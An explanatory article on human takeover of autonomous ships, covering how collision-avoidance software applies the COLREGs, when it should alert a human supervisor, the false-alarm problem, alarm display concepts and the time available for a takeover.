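# Human takeover of autonomous ships in collision situations

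## How an autonomous ship avoids collisions, and what the supervisor is for

An autonomous ship is a vessel on which software does some of the work that bridge officers would otherwise do. To avoid collisions, it relies on an autonomous navigation system, the sensors and programs that detect other traffic, judge the risk of collision, and plan and steer a manoeuvre around it. On most of the commercial ships that sail this way today, a person still supervises the software, either on board or from a remote operations centre, a room ashore with screens and controls. The supervisor has to step in when the system cannot handle a situation or is about to do the wrong thing. A takeover is the transfer of control from the system to the supervisor, whichever of the two starts it.

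In a chapter of *Human-Centred Autonomous Shipping*, edited by Lützhöft and Earthy, Margareta Lützhöft and Thomas Porathe describe how the officer on watch on a conventional ship has to avoid collisions while keeping track of the voyage. These tasks can conflict, because a turn that clears another ship may lead into shallow water. The officer builds a mental picture of the traffic by looking out of the window and adding information from radar, the electronic chart and AIS (the automatic identification system, which broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio). When nothing is in the way, an autopilot usually steers. The crew is the backup when equipment fails, and both regulation and ship design assume this. With an autonomous navigation system, software makes the decisions about other traffic, but the crew is still assumed to be the backup.

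### One crossing, from detection to manoeuvre

In this example, a ship under engine power is heading due north at 12 knots on open water in clear weather. A knot is one nautical mile (1,852 metres) per hour, and all miles here are nautical. A second ship, also under engine power, is 3 miles east and 4 miles north of the first, heading due west at 10 knots. It is 5 miles away, about 37 degrees to the right of the first ship's bow.

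To avoid another vessel or object, the system first has to detect it. Rule 5 of the COLREGs, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight, hearing and every other suitable means, thorough enough for a full appraisal of the situation. NOAA, the US ocean agency, reprints the regulations in *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*. Autonomous ships try to meet this requirement with several sensors. The Japanese ferry Olympia Dream Seto combines AIS, radar and other equipment to locate the ships around it, according to The Japan News' *Autonomous Passenger Ship Connects Mainland with Remote Island in Seto Inland Sea* (2026). Each of these sensors has gaps. Many small boats carry no AIS, and Rule 6, on safe speed, requires navigators to allow for the possibility that radar may not detect small craft and floating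 objects in time.

The system next links successive detections of the same object into a track, because a single radar echo gives only a position. It uses the track to estimate the object's course and speed, which every later step depends on.

Then the system assesses the risk. The closest point of approach, CPA, is the point at which two vessels will be nearest to each other if neither changes course or speed, and TCPA is the time until they reach it. Seafarers commonly use the distance at that point, together with TCPA, to decide whether to act, according to *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance* (2024). Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach*, give the formulas in vector form. In plain coordinates, let x and y be the other ship's distance to the east and north, and let u and w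 be its eastward and northward speed minus the own ship's. Then:

TCPA = −(x·u + y·w) / (u² + w²)

CPA distance = |u·y − w·x| / √(u² + w²)

In the example, x = 3, y = 4, u = −10 and w = −12. TCPA is 78/244 of an hour, or 19 minutes. The CPA distance is 4/15.6, or 0.26 miles, about 475 metres. That is uncomfortably close for two large ships in open water.

Both formulas assume that the ships hold steady courses and speeds. A negative TCPA means that the closest approach has already happened and the ships are moving apart, so a small CPA distance alone does not prove danger. Dietrich and colleagues, who treat each ship as a circle, show that two ships not yet touching are on a collision course only if TCPA is positive and the CPA distance is smaller than the sum of their radii.

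The numbers are also sensitive to small errors in the other ship's speed. If it is really making 9 knots, the CPA distance is zero and the ships collide in 20 minutes. At 11 knots, they pass half a mile apart after 18 minutes. A tracker that is unsure by one knot either way could therefore report "18 to 20 minutes" and "0 to 0.5 miles". A cautious reader who takes the worst end of each range would expect a collision in 18 minutes, which no speed within the range would produce. This illustrates a general result in the same paper, that bounds computed separately for the two figures lose the connection between them.

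Rule 7 covers this step for human navigators. They must use all available means to determine whether a risk of collision exists, must not rely on scanty radar information, and must assume there is a risk if in doubt. The traditional test is whether the other ship's compass bearing changes appreciably as it approaches. If it does not, a risk exists. In the example, the bearing moves from 37 to 34 degrees in ten minutes. The rule does not specify whether three degrees is "appreciable", and it states that risk may exist even when the bearing clearly changes, for instance close to a very large ship. Software needs numerical limits, and *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that includes another vessel in the calculation only when its TCPA and CPA distance are both below preset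 values.

The system must now classify the encounter, because the type determines which vessel must manoeuvre. Under Rule 13, an overtaking vessel, one that comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind its beam (the line straight out to the side), must keep clear. Under Rule 14, two power-driven vessels that meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses both turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side. Under Rule 15, when two vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard side keeps out of the way and, if circumstances allow, does not cross ahead. The ship in the example has the other to starboard, so it is the give-way vessel and the other is the stand-on vessel.

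Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to take early and substantial action. Rule 17 first requires the stand-on vessel to hold its course and speed. The stand-on vessel may act on its own as soon as it becomes apparent that the other vessel is not giving way, and it must act once the ships are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone. If it acts in a crossing while action is still optional, it should avoid turning to port for a vessel on its port side. Rule 17 does not specify a distance or time for any of these stages.

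Rule 8 describes what a good manoeuvre looks like. It comes in ample time, it is large enough for the other ship to notice by eye or radar, it is not a string of small changes, and it results in passing at a safe distance. The same formulas give the options for the ship in the example, on the unrealistic assumption that it turns instantly:

| Own ship's action | CPA distance (miles) | Minutes from now | Passes the other ship |
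| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holds course | 0.26 | 19 | astern |
| Turns 5° to starboard now | 0.51 | 18 | astern |
| Turns 30° to starboard now | 1.72 | 15 | astern |
| Turns 30° to starboard in ten minutes | 0.95 | 17 | astern |
| Turns 30° to port now | 1.36 | 26 | ahead |

The five-degree turn doubles the passing distance, but the other ship's officer might never notice it. Waiting ten minutes to make the big turn reduces the passing distance it gains by more than half. The turn to port works geometrically but crosses ahead of the stand-on vessel, a maneuver the ship should avoid under Rule 15.

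Patil and colleagues turn this reasoning into an optimisation problem. For each threatening ship, their method computes the velocity obstacle, the set of own-ship velocities that would end in a collision if the other ship carried on unchanged. This set forms a cone on a chart of possible velocities. The COLREGs determine the side on which the ship must leave the cone, and the planner picks the remaining velocity closest to the one the ship would have without traffic. The method widens the cones to allow for sensor error. If no permissible velocity is left, it slows the ship to a stop. An objective like this favours the smallest change that clears the cone, but Rule 8 calls for a change the other ship will notice, so a designer has to add that requirement separately. The evidence for the method so far comes from simulated encounters.

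Execution is the last step. A loaded ship responds slowly, so the planner moves the commanded velocity towards its target by a limited amount in each cycle, and the actual passing distances are smaller than those in the table. Rule 8 also requires the manoeuvre's effectiveness to be checked until the other ship is past and clear, so the whole sequence repeats with fresh measurements each time.

### What the rules leave to judgement

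The COLREGs use terms such as "ample time", "substantial", "safe distance" and "nearly ahead", which they leave to an experienced officer to interpret. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) names the lack of standard numerical definitions as a main obstacle to putting the COLREGs into algorithms, so programmers supply their own. *Staying on Spec* (2026), a paper on checking a ship's behaviour against formal rules while it sails, treats an approach within 10 degrees either side of the bow as head-on and an approach from the right as a crossing. This is a reasonable reading, but it means that both ships must turn at 9 degrees, while at 11 degrees one of them must hold its course. Two ships whose programmers chose different limits could classify the same meeting differently.

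The rules also require a navigator who is in doubt about whether there is a risk of collision to assume that there is (Rule 7), and the same applies to overtaking (Rule 13) and meeting head-on (Rule 14). An officer generally knows when he is unsure, but a program has to compute its uncertainty, and somebody has to decide how much uncertainty counts as doubt.

Which ship must give way depends on the type of vessel and the visibility as well as the geometry. Under Rule 18 a power-driven vessel keeps out of the way of one that is fishing, sailing or unable to manoeuvre properly. If the other ship in the example came from the port side, the own ship would normally stand on, but it would have to give way if the other ship were trawling. So the system has to recognise what the other vessel is doing, which may mean reading its lights or the shapes it hoists. Rules 11 to 18 apply only while each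 ship can see the other by eye. In fog Rule 19 replaces them. Neither ship then has the right to stand on, and a ship that detects another by radar alone must take avoiding action in ample time if danger is developing. A system that works mainly by radar therefore still has to establish whether a person could see the other ship by eye.

The encounter types are defined for two vessels. With three, a ship may have to hold its course for one and turn for another, and the rules offer no formula for that, only the general provisions of Rule 2. The first half of Rule 2 does not excuse anyone who neglects a precaution required by the ordinary practice of seamen or by the special circumstances of the case. The second half allows departures from the other rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. A program can follow Rules 13 to 17 exactly and still violate Rule 2, and no one has a complete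 list of what the ordinary practice of seamen includes.

The same *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* covers one attempt to narrow the gap. The system uses fuzzy logic (a method for calculating with degrees of truth) to convert distance, relative speed and manoeuvrability into grades such as "slightly adjust" or "strongly avoid". The review also cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which violations of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor. People often break these rules, so the argument for a supervisor has to be the testable claim that a person will cope with situations nobody wrote into the program, not that humans follow the rules better than software does.

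### Where the supervisor sits

In the simplest arrangement, the supervisor stays on the bridge. The Japan News reported that in a December 2025 demonstration, the captain of the ferry Olympia Dream Seto only followed the route and surrounding traffic on a monitor and touched no controls, while other ships deliberately got in the ferry's way. A captain on the bridge can look out of the window and has the controls within reach.

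In the second arrangement the supervisor is on board but off watch. Ships have long run their engine rooms this way, leaving them unattended for periods with an alarm to call the engineer. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), which certifies ships, is now studying a "conditional unmanned bridge" with the shipowner Polaris, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the navigation firm Avikus. The test case is an ore carrier of 325,000 tonnes deadweight, whose bridge would be empty only in defined low-risk conditions such as open-ocean passages. Polaris is to supply figures on how quickly its crews respond, because an officer answering the alarm must first reach the bridge. Avikus, which sells the navigation system, expects this to be the first form of autonomous shipping on the market under the new voluntary code of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), according to The Maritime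 Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*.

The supervisor may instead sit ashore and depend entirely on the ship's sensors and the communications link. One shore crew may look after a single vessel, but owners hope to save money by giving each crew several. Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* describes how the SEAMLESS project, with the Norwegian research institute SINTEF as its technical coordinator, demonstrated this in the Oslofjord in 2026. In normal operation, the crew's screens show only the most critical information from each ship. When one ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts the crew and the screens switch to a full view of that ship. If several ships need help at once, another crew takes over responsibility, provided one is free.

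The survey company Ocean Infinity already runs several uncrewed vessels at a time from one shore centre in its coastal surveillance work in the Middle East. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*, its president of data services, Haagensen (2026), calls this more demanding than the traditional way of working, because nobody is there to fix things by hand and the company has to design its recovery procedures in advance. He has an interest in the business, but saying that the work is more demanding does little to promote it.

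### Two ways a takeover begins

In a system-requested takeover, the ship detects a problem and raises an alarm. It might lose track of the crossing vessel in heavy rain, or enter conditions its designers did not approve it for. In a supervisor-initiated takeover, the supervisor notices something the system has not reported. The tracker may have estimated a ship's speed at 11 knots when it is 9, or the software may have misclassified a trawler as a cargo ship. The system raises no alarm in these cases because its own calculations show no problem.

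The choice of arrangement therefore affects safety as well as comfort. An off-watch officer in a cabin can respond to an alarm but can't notice an error that doesn't trigger one. A shore crew monitoring six ships on reduced displays isn't much better placed. Only someone following that ship's traffic at the time can start a takeover without an alarm.

Studies use different terms. Some call a takeover requested by the system a "handover", while others use "takeover" whether or not the system requested it. A published takeover time is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether the system or the person initiated the takeover, and whether the person was already watching.

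Either way, the supervisor needs situation awareness. The usual definition, from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels. The first is perceiving what is there, such as a ship 5 miles off, 37 degrees to starboard, heading west. The second is understanding what it means. In this case the ships are crossing, the own ship must give way, and if it doesn't, they will pass within 475 metres of each other. The third is projecting what will happen next, including what a 30-degree turn would do and whether it would bring the ship too close to another vessel. A supervisor can perceive every vessel on the screen and still not know which ones must give way.

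The supervisor also has to know what the system is doing. Mode confusion, in which a person is mistaken about which functions the automation is controlling, is a familiar problem in aviation and automated cars, and it applies to ships too.

### Ships that work this way in 2026

Japan has gone furthest with ordinary commercial vessels. By the end of March 2026 its transport ministry had approved four: the ferry Olympia Dream Seto, the container ships Genbu and Mikage, and the Hokuren Maru No. 2, which carries trucks. *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* likens their operation to Level 4 on the scale for self-driving cars, where the system needs no human driver within set conditions. This comparison fits the certificate better than daily practice on the ferry, which carries up to 500 people and keeps crew aboard to monitor the trip and deal with emergencies. Shore centres support the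 four ships, and in March the one at Nishinomiya supported two of them at once. For the ferry, this support has included analysing the weather and monitoring the equipment for faults, tasks that fall short of supervising collision avoidance.

The Hokuren Maru No. 2 is perhaps the hardest test of the four. It is 173 metres long and sails a route with many fishing vessels, rough weather and fog. In its first trials, in October 2023, the system had an average operational rate of 96 percent, according to The Maritime Executive's *Japan Certifies Its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation* (2026). If that is a share of sailing time, people were still navigating for about one hour in twenty-five. The system was improved after those trials and before certification.

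The container ship Zhi Fei sailed, berthed and handled cargo at Qingdao, China, without crew intervention on deck, FreshPlaza reported in February 2026 in *China's Zhi Fei completes full unmanned port operation*. The ship can still be operated manually or remotely. Vessels with nobody on board are mostly small, and they survey seabeds and inspect cables and pipelines. In *Autonomy Offshore*, Reiner (2026) still considers large cargo ships crossing oceans without a crew a longer-term prospect.

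Norway is moving ship crew jobs ashore one at a time. Three ships there sail without a chief engineer, Krogness reports, because one chief engineer oversees all three from a remote operations centre. The navigator's job is due to move next, then the captain's, and each move needs separate approval. The builders of the all-electric ferry Marit designed it to cross the Oslofjord with no crew, but in July 2026 it was still waiting for final approval and carried two people who could take control if necessary.

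## Deciding when the ship should call for a human

In a system-requested takeover, the software decides when to call the human supervisor. In busy water, the autonomous navigation system keeps detecting vessels on courses that would bring them too close, and it can handle nearly all of them by itself. It should call the supervisor only for the rest, so it needs tests it can compute, each with a limit that somebody has to choose.

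### What can trigger a call

The clearest reason to call is that the planner finds no acceptable manoeuvre. In the velocity-obstacle method of Patil and colleagues, this happens when no permissible velocity lies outside the cones. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, describe another common type of planner, which simulates a fixed set of course and speed changes and gives each a penalty for collision risk, breaches of the COLREGs and effort. One option always has the lowest penalty, even if all of them are bad, so the designer must also set a penalty above which the best option is unacceptable. Their own system, which they tried on a small research vessel in a sheltered harbour, draws short straight paths over the camera image and discards any that come within 40 pixels of something other than water. If no path remains, the vessel holds its position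 and the system notifies the remote operations centre.

A seemingly simpler trigger is a limit on the predicted CPA distance, which has to be calculated along the course the ship plans to take. The ship in the earlier crossing example would pass 0.26 miles from the other vessel if it held its course, but 1.72 miles from it after the ordinary give-way turn it was about to make. With a half-mile limit, a prediction based on its current course would raise an unnecessary alarm. The system should also wait until several updates agree before it calls for a human. Otherwise a noisy track close to the limit would start and stop the alarm repeatedly.

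Another vessel may be breaking the rules. The software can't observe the other officer's intentions, so when the other ship has to give way, the system compares that ship's latest course and speed with those at the start of the encounter. It calls for a human if no clear change has appeared by a preset TCPA. Because the tracker averages over several detections, it registers turns late, and some of these alarms will sound just after the other ship has started to turn.

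Deciding when to call is harder for objects that the system cannot classify. A classifier, the program that sorts detected objects into categories such as "sailing boat" or "buoy", can attach a score to each answer. The ship can call for a human when the score is low or when sensors disagree, for instance when radar shows an echo but the camera image shows nothing at that spot. But these checks rarely help with a hazard that fits none of the categories. Christensen and colleagues give as examples a flag that warns of divers below, a vessel on fire and a keep-out sign, where the right action depends on what the thing means as well as where it is. They use a fast monitor that compares a numerical summary of the camera image with earlier experience and raises an alert if the scene is too unfamiliar. The monitor can flag an object without having a category for it, but they have tried it on only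 a few cases at sea.

Some sensor faults are easier to find than others. A radar that stops sending data is obvious, but a false satellite position may look normal until the system compares it with the radar distance to a known piece of coast. In heavy rain the radar may be working as designed and still miss a small boat among the echoes from the rain, so the system has to estimate how far away it could detect one. At the 15.6-knot closing speed in the crossing example, a vessel first detected at two miles is almost eight minutes away, while one first detected at half a mile is less than two minutes away.

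Finally, the ship may leave the conditions it was approved for. The classification society Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, distinguishes two sets of limits in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*. The operational design domain covers the environmental, geographical and operational conditions for safe operation. The operational envelope adds how the systems are configured, how they change between operating states, and how tasks are divided between people and automation. The system can directly compare wind, visibility and position with the approved limits. A 2024 draft of the IMO code, which Christensen and colleagues quote, requires a ship that leaves its envelope to notify its crew and the operator and to enter a predefined fallback state. This is the lowest-risk condition the ship can put itself in when it can't continue as planned.

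This last trigger is often the easiest to time. The planner can work out hours ahead when a ship on a fixed route will reach the edge of its approved area, and forecasts may give similar notice of fog or strong wind. The supervisor can then take control before the ship reaches either limit, without an alarm.

### What the ship cannot report

All of these triggers need some sign of trouble in the system's own data. If a wooden boat has no AIS and the radar never detects it, the system has no track for it, and so no CPA distance to compare with a limit. The planner will still find plenty of acceptable manoeuvres, even though one of them may run over the boat.

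Thomas Porathe, who designs alarm displays for remote operations centres, acknowledges in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships* (2022) that his display will not open if the system has not detected a developing situation. His earlier paper, *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, also covers the case in which the system detects a problem but misdiagnoses it. The supervisor then gets an alarm with irrelevant information and loses time on it.

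A fallback manoeuvre can't make up for a missed or late alert, because it also needs an alert to start. Christensen and colleagues say that their manoeuvre does not guarantee detection and that other parts of the ship's software must handle missed or late alerts. A second monitor with its own sensor sometimes helps, since a camera may show a boat that the radar missed, but both may miss it at night or in fog. If no alert comes, the supervisor has to notice the problem from a camera image, the radar picture or a radio call.

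### Calling early or calling late

When the system detects a possible problem, it can call a human immediately, based on a prediction that may be wrong, or wait until the prediction is better.

If the other ship's estimated speed is off by one knot, its predicted position is off by about 31 metres for every minute ahead. In the crossing example, the closest approach is 19 minutes away, so the error grows to almost 590 metres, which is more than the predicted passing distance of 475 metres. If the prediction is made five minutes before the closest approach, the same speed error puts the position off by only about 155 metres. At two minutes, the error is about 60 metres, but the ships are only about 0.6 miles apart and a large ship may no longer be able to turn away in time.

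The other ship's behaviour adds more uncertainty than the tracking does. If it has to give way and hasn't turned 12 minutes before the closest approach, its officer may be planning to turn in a minute or two, so an alarm then would usually be unnecessary. If it still hasn't turned with four minutes left, an alarm is much more likely to be justified, but the supervisor has lost eight minutes they could have used to understand the traffic. Estimates of how long people need to take over range from about twenty seconds to several minutes, so the supervisor may need those eight minutes to take over in time.

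In a Norwegian simulator experiment, the ship notified an officer of a difficult situation and showed a proposed manoeuvre, and the officer came to the bridge and decided whether to overrule it. The designers allowed one to two minutes between the notification and the start of the ship's own manoeuvre, and the ship took no action in between. They chose this interval to give the officer enough time to assess the situation while keeping the notification accurate enough. They reasoned that traffic is hard to predict far ahead, so a very early notification would lead to many false alarms, missed alarms or both.

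A window of one to two minutes is a sensible compromise, but the researchers did not test whether it is the best length. They drew up the ship's manoeuvres by hand and had no working prediction software, so they could not compare the accuracy of predictions one minute and five minutes ahead. They suggest trying longer and shorter windows. Their ship was an 80-metre container vessel that manoeuvred well, in a fjord three to four miles wide, and a loaded ore carrier would need a different figure. The window also ends when the ship begins its manoeuvre, which is earlier than the last moment at which a collision can be prevented, so it does not measure how long a supervisor has to prevent one.

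### How many of the alarms are real

Even an accurate trigger can produce mostly false alarms if real problems are rare. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 1 encounter in 200 needs a human, and that the trigger fires in 95 percent of those encounters and in 5 percent of the ones the ship could have handled alone.

Out of 20,000 encounters, 100 need a human. The trigger catches 95 of them and misses 5. Of the other 19,900, it fires in 995. The supervisor therefore gets 1,090 alarms, of which 95 are real:

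95 / (95 + 995) = 0.087, or about 9 percent.

The table shows the effects of design changes. The rows with two triggers assume that the triggers' errors are independent, which is optimistic for sensors on the same ship in the same weather.

| Per 20,000 encounters | Need a human | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original trigger | 100 | 95 | 995 | 9% |
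| Fires in only 1% of harmless encounters | 100 | 95 | 199 | 32% |
| Two triggers, either can raise the alarm | 100 | almost 100 | 1,940 | 5% |
| Two triggers, both must fire | 100 | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| Better navigation system, needs a human in 1 encounter in 1,000 | 20 | 19 | 999 | 2% |

Adding a second monitor to catch what the first one misses nearly doubles the false alarms. Requiring both monitors to agree makes each alarm much more likely to be real, but it doubles the real cases missed, from 5 to 10. I expect a buyer to overlook the last row.

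If the navigation system improves but the trigger doesn't, a smaller share of the trigger's alarms will be real, because there will be fewer real problems to detect.

When only 9 percent of alarms are genuine, there is a 40 percent chance that a new supervisor's first ten will all be false. People who learn that an alarm rarely means anything usually answer it more slowly, check less carefully or silence it before looking. Human-factors researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. It is hard to train away because it is a reasonable response to the alarms people have had. A conscientious supervisor may instead take control when there is no need, which is also risky. In the Norwegian experiment, two unnecessary interventions ended with ships too close together.

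Each false alarm makes the supervisor less likely to respond well to the next alarm, so a rule for when to call shouldn't treat every false alarm as the same small harm to be weighed against a collision. If it did, and missing a real case were a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, the ship should call whenever the chance that it needs help is above about one in a thousand. The original trigger easily meets that standard, since about one in eleven of its alarms is real, but so would a trigger whose alarms were false 99 times out of 100. Rule 7, which tells navigators to assume a risk of collision when in doubt, doesn't settle when to call, because a ship can follow it by slowing down or turning early without calling anybody.

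Alarms can become less effective even when they are correct. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, describes what happened to the cruise ship Viking Sky, which was off Norway with 1,373 people on board on 23 March 2019. Between five and nine that morning, its diesel generators set off 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. Staff in the engine control room acknowledged each alarm, and each cleared within seconds. That afternoon, while the ship was in a storm and close to land, the generators shut down automatically to prevent damage, and at 13:58 the ship lost all power and propulsion. It drifted to within about a ship's length of the rocks before the crew restarted the engines.

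Porathe wrote this before the final accident report and calls his account a probable scenario. He presumes that the engine crew did not realise the warnings could lead to a sudden shutdown. The alarms showed the oil level, but the crew also needed to know what the automation would do in response and when.

### Porathe's alarm and handover concepts

Porathe proposes a screen he calls the "quickly getting into the loop display". He designed it for a supervisor ashore who is idle or busy with another ship when an alarm sounds. It opens automatically and always has the same layout, so supervisors can learn in training where to look.

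The colour of the border shows the urgency. In the 2022 version, Porathe uses yellow for information, orange for a warning and red for an alarm. An icon in the top left corner shows the type of problem, such as a mechanical failure or a navigation hazard. For a possible collision, the icon shows the other ship's type and size, and the angle from which someone on the bridge would see it. Another symbol shows the wind and current, whether it is day or night, and whether visibility is poor enough for Rule 19 to apply. A chart or camera view accompanies the text.

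In his worked example, a vessel is approaching from the port side and should give way, but shows no sign of doing so. The border is orange, and the text describes the problem, cites the part of Rule 17 that allows the stand-on vessel to act, and states that the ship will do so in 36 seconds. A clock counts down, and the supervisor can order the manoeuvre sooner. In the 2023 version, Porathe specifies that an orange warning needs no action from the supervisor, as the ship will make the turn anyway.

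The supervisor can also click on an alternative manoeuvre on the display. In an earlier sketch by Porathe, manoeuvres that comply with the COLREGs are green and the others are yellow or red. The display can also show other courses the approaching vessel might take. If that vessel's officer says by radio what he is about to do, the supervisor clicks on the matching route and the system plans with the new information. As a last resort, the supervisor can press a button on a joystick to suspend automatic control and steer the ship directly.

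The display follows a rule that the automation must never give up and hand the ship to an unprepared person. Porathe draws this lesson from Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its automation lost its speed readings and left an inexperienced pilot to fly the aircraft. An autonomous ship should always be carrying out a plan, which the supervisor may overrule, and it will continue with that plan if the supervisor is slow or the link fails. He concedes that no designer can fully achieve this, because nobody can foresee every situation. It is hardest with the first trigger in this section, when the planner has found no acceptable manoeuvre, because the plan on the screen can then be little more than the fallback state.

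Graded warnings ease the choice between early and late calls, because the ship can send a yellow notice early and save the red alarm for later. Suppose the 1,090 calls in the illustrative figures above were yellow notices, and nine in ten of the unnecessary ones were for situations that resolved before a red alarm was due. About 100 false red alarms would remain alongside the 95 real ones, so roughly half would be real. The supervisor would also have had some minutes to look at the traffic before each red alarm. But this works only if people read the yellow notices, and they may stop after a few hundred that came to nothing. The 18 oil alarms on the Viking Sky also gave early notice, but did not prevent the blackout.

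How early the ship should call also depends on how ready the supervisor is to respond. Porathe writes that whether a handover should allow "six seconds or six minutes" depends on how complex the situation is and how far the supervisor's attention has drifted. An officer who has been following the encounter may need only seconds, while one who has been working on another vessel probably needs minutes. He therefore proposes operator readiness levels, a schedule that assigns each supervisor a maximum response time for each part of the shift, which the ship uses to decide when to call.

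Calling less attentive supervisors earlier would make their alarms less reliable, because the ship would have to predict the other ship's position further ahead. Suppose a ship must begin its manoeuvre four minutes before the closest approach. If its supervisor can respond in 30 seconds, it can call four and a half minutes before the closest approach, when a one-knot error in the other ship's speed amounts to about 140 metres. If the supervisor needs five minutes, it must call nine minutes before, when the same error amounts to about 280 metres. A schedule also records only how ready a supervisor is supposed to be, so it does not show whether that person has just left the desk.

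None of the three papers reports a test. The 2021 paper was desk research, and Porathe writes that pandemic restrictions prevented interviews with the display's intended users. In 2022 he left testing to future studies, and the 2023 paper is another concept paper, though it mentions research under way at the Shore Control Lab in Trondheim. According to Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design*, a newer workstation for remote operation has since been tried on the autonomous ferry milliAmpere1, but that is not evidence about Porathe's warnings. No trial of the display itself seems to have been published. The gap is typical of the field. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction*, a 2025 review, found that research on human factors in autonomous shipping and the practical use of that research both remain limited and lag behind the technology.

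A short demonstration with a few real emergencies would probably make the display seem more effective than it is, because supervisors pay attention to the first few alarms. A fair trial would have to last long enough for them to experience many false alarms, and include some cases where the system's diagnosis is wrong.

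## Working out how much time there is for a takeover

Whoever designs or approves a takeover has to compare two durations. The time budget runs from the alarm to the last moment at which a manoeuvre can still prevent the collision. The takeover time runs from the alarm to the supervisor's first deliberate and informed control action. If a supervisor needs five minutes but the alarm comes three minutes before the ship must turn, the supervisor will act too late. A designer can calculate the time budget from the geometry of the encounter and how the ship handles, but can only learn the takeover time by observing people.

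### The time budget

The calculation starts with the time until the vessels would collide if neither changed course or speed. The designer subtracts the time the ship needs to turn or slow down enough to pass clear, then the time the alarm takes to reach the supervisor and the time the supervisor's command takes to reach the rudder or engine.

time budget = time to collision − manoeuvring time − communication and control delay

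A takeover is feasible only if the takeover time is no longer than the time budget.

Communication delay is close to zero for an operator on the bridge, but an operator ashore faces it both when data arrives from the ship and when commands are sent back. A total delay of two seconds hardly matters to a cargo ship with eight minutes to act, but it uses up a tenth of the time if only 20 seconds are available. The operator ashore also sees other vessels at their earlier positions, and a boat travelling at 20 knots moves about ten metres each second.

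If the data connection fails completely, the supervisor ashore can't take over, however early the alarm. Schipper and Hijdra (2025) call this a critical concern in *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, a study of inland vessels for the Dutch waterways agency Rijkswaterstaat. After such a failure, control has to return to the wheelhouse (the bridge of an inland vessel), which may be empty. They conclude that a competent operator must stay there unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track. Someone elsewhere on board might not get back to the controls in time.

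### How long a ship takes to turn or stop

When the rudder turns, a large ship at first carries on almost straight, then settles into a curve and loses speed. The advance is the distance it travels in its original direction between the rudder order and the moment its heading has changed by 90 degrees. The tactical diameter is the distance it has moved sideways when its heading has changed by 180 degrees. The stopping distance is the length of its path from the order "full astern" until it stops.

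The IMO's *Standards for Ship Manoeuvrability* (2002) limit the advance of new ships of 100 metres or more to 4.5 ship lengths, the tactical diameter to 5 and the stopping distance to 15, although a national authority may allow a stopping distance of up to 20 for a ship of very large displacement. Many ships do better than these limits. However, the limits apply to calm, deep water, and ships generally turn wider in shallow water.

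The table applies the limits to ships of three lengths. The longest, at about 340 metres, represents an ore carrier like the one in the unmanned-bridge study. The other two are the Hokuren Maru No. 2 and the container vessel in the Norwegian simulator experiment. The standards don't bind a ship as small as the container vessel, so its row only shows the effect of scale. The times are rough calculations that assume the ship is travelling at 15 knots, loses no speed in the turn and slows at a constant rate when stopping.

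| Ship length | Advance | Time to turn 90° | Stopping distance | Time to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 340 m | 1,530 m (0.8 miles) | 4.4 min | 5,100 m (2.8 miles) | 22 min |
| 173 m | 779 m (0.4 miles) | 2.2 min | 2,595 m (1.4 miles) | 11 min |
| 80 m | 360 m (0.2 miles) | 1 min | 1,200 m (0.6 miles) | 5 min |

All three ships need far less room to turn than to stop, so where there is enough water to turn in, the last moment to begin a turn comes later than the last moment to begin stopping. The advance and the stopping distance are both measured from the moment the order is given. They already include the seconds the rudder takes to swing across or the engine takes to reverse, so adding those seconds to the control delay would count them twice.

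For a small boat, the designer has to measure the turning and stopping distances in trials, at the boat's working speed and with its usual load.

The person taking over needs these figures too. Schipper and Hijdra suggest that a remote operator's briefing start from the IMO's guidance on what a ship's master should tell a pilot who comes aboard. That guidance covers the rate of turn at different speeds, the turning circles, the stopping distances and any unusual handling. A supervisor with six different ships has to avoid mixing up their figures.

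### Two ships meeting head-on

Suppose two ships approach each other head-on, each at 15 knots. They close at 30 knots, or half a mile a minute. An alarm at 6 miles comes 12 minutes before the collision. If the last safe turn is at 2 miles, the ships have 4 miles to cover before then, so the time budget is 8 minutes.

Two miles is about the right margin for a ship as large as the ore carrier. Turning through 90 degrees takes the carrier 4.4 minutes and uses up 0.8 miles of the distance between the ships. The other ship covers another 1.1 miles in that time, for a total of 1.9 miles. The turn leaves the carrier about 850 metres to the side of its old track. A real ship would slow down in the turn and need a little more distance.

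An 80-metre ship could wait until the two ships were 0.8 miles apart, then turn through 90 degrees and run straight on until it was the same 850 metres off its track. The alarm at 6 miles would give its supervisor more than ten minutes.

Both figures describe the last moment at which one ship can still avoid a collision by itself. Under Rules 8 and 14, both ships should have turned long before then. The officer on the other ship may also lose patience and do something unexpected while the supervisor is still reading the screen. A manoeuvre planned for the end of the eight minutes is therefore a very bad one. If the alarm comes at 3 miles instead of 6, the supervisor has two minutes instead of eight, because the carrier still needs the same distance to turn.

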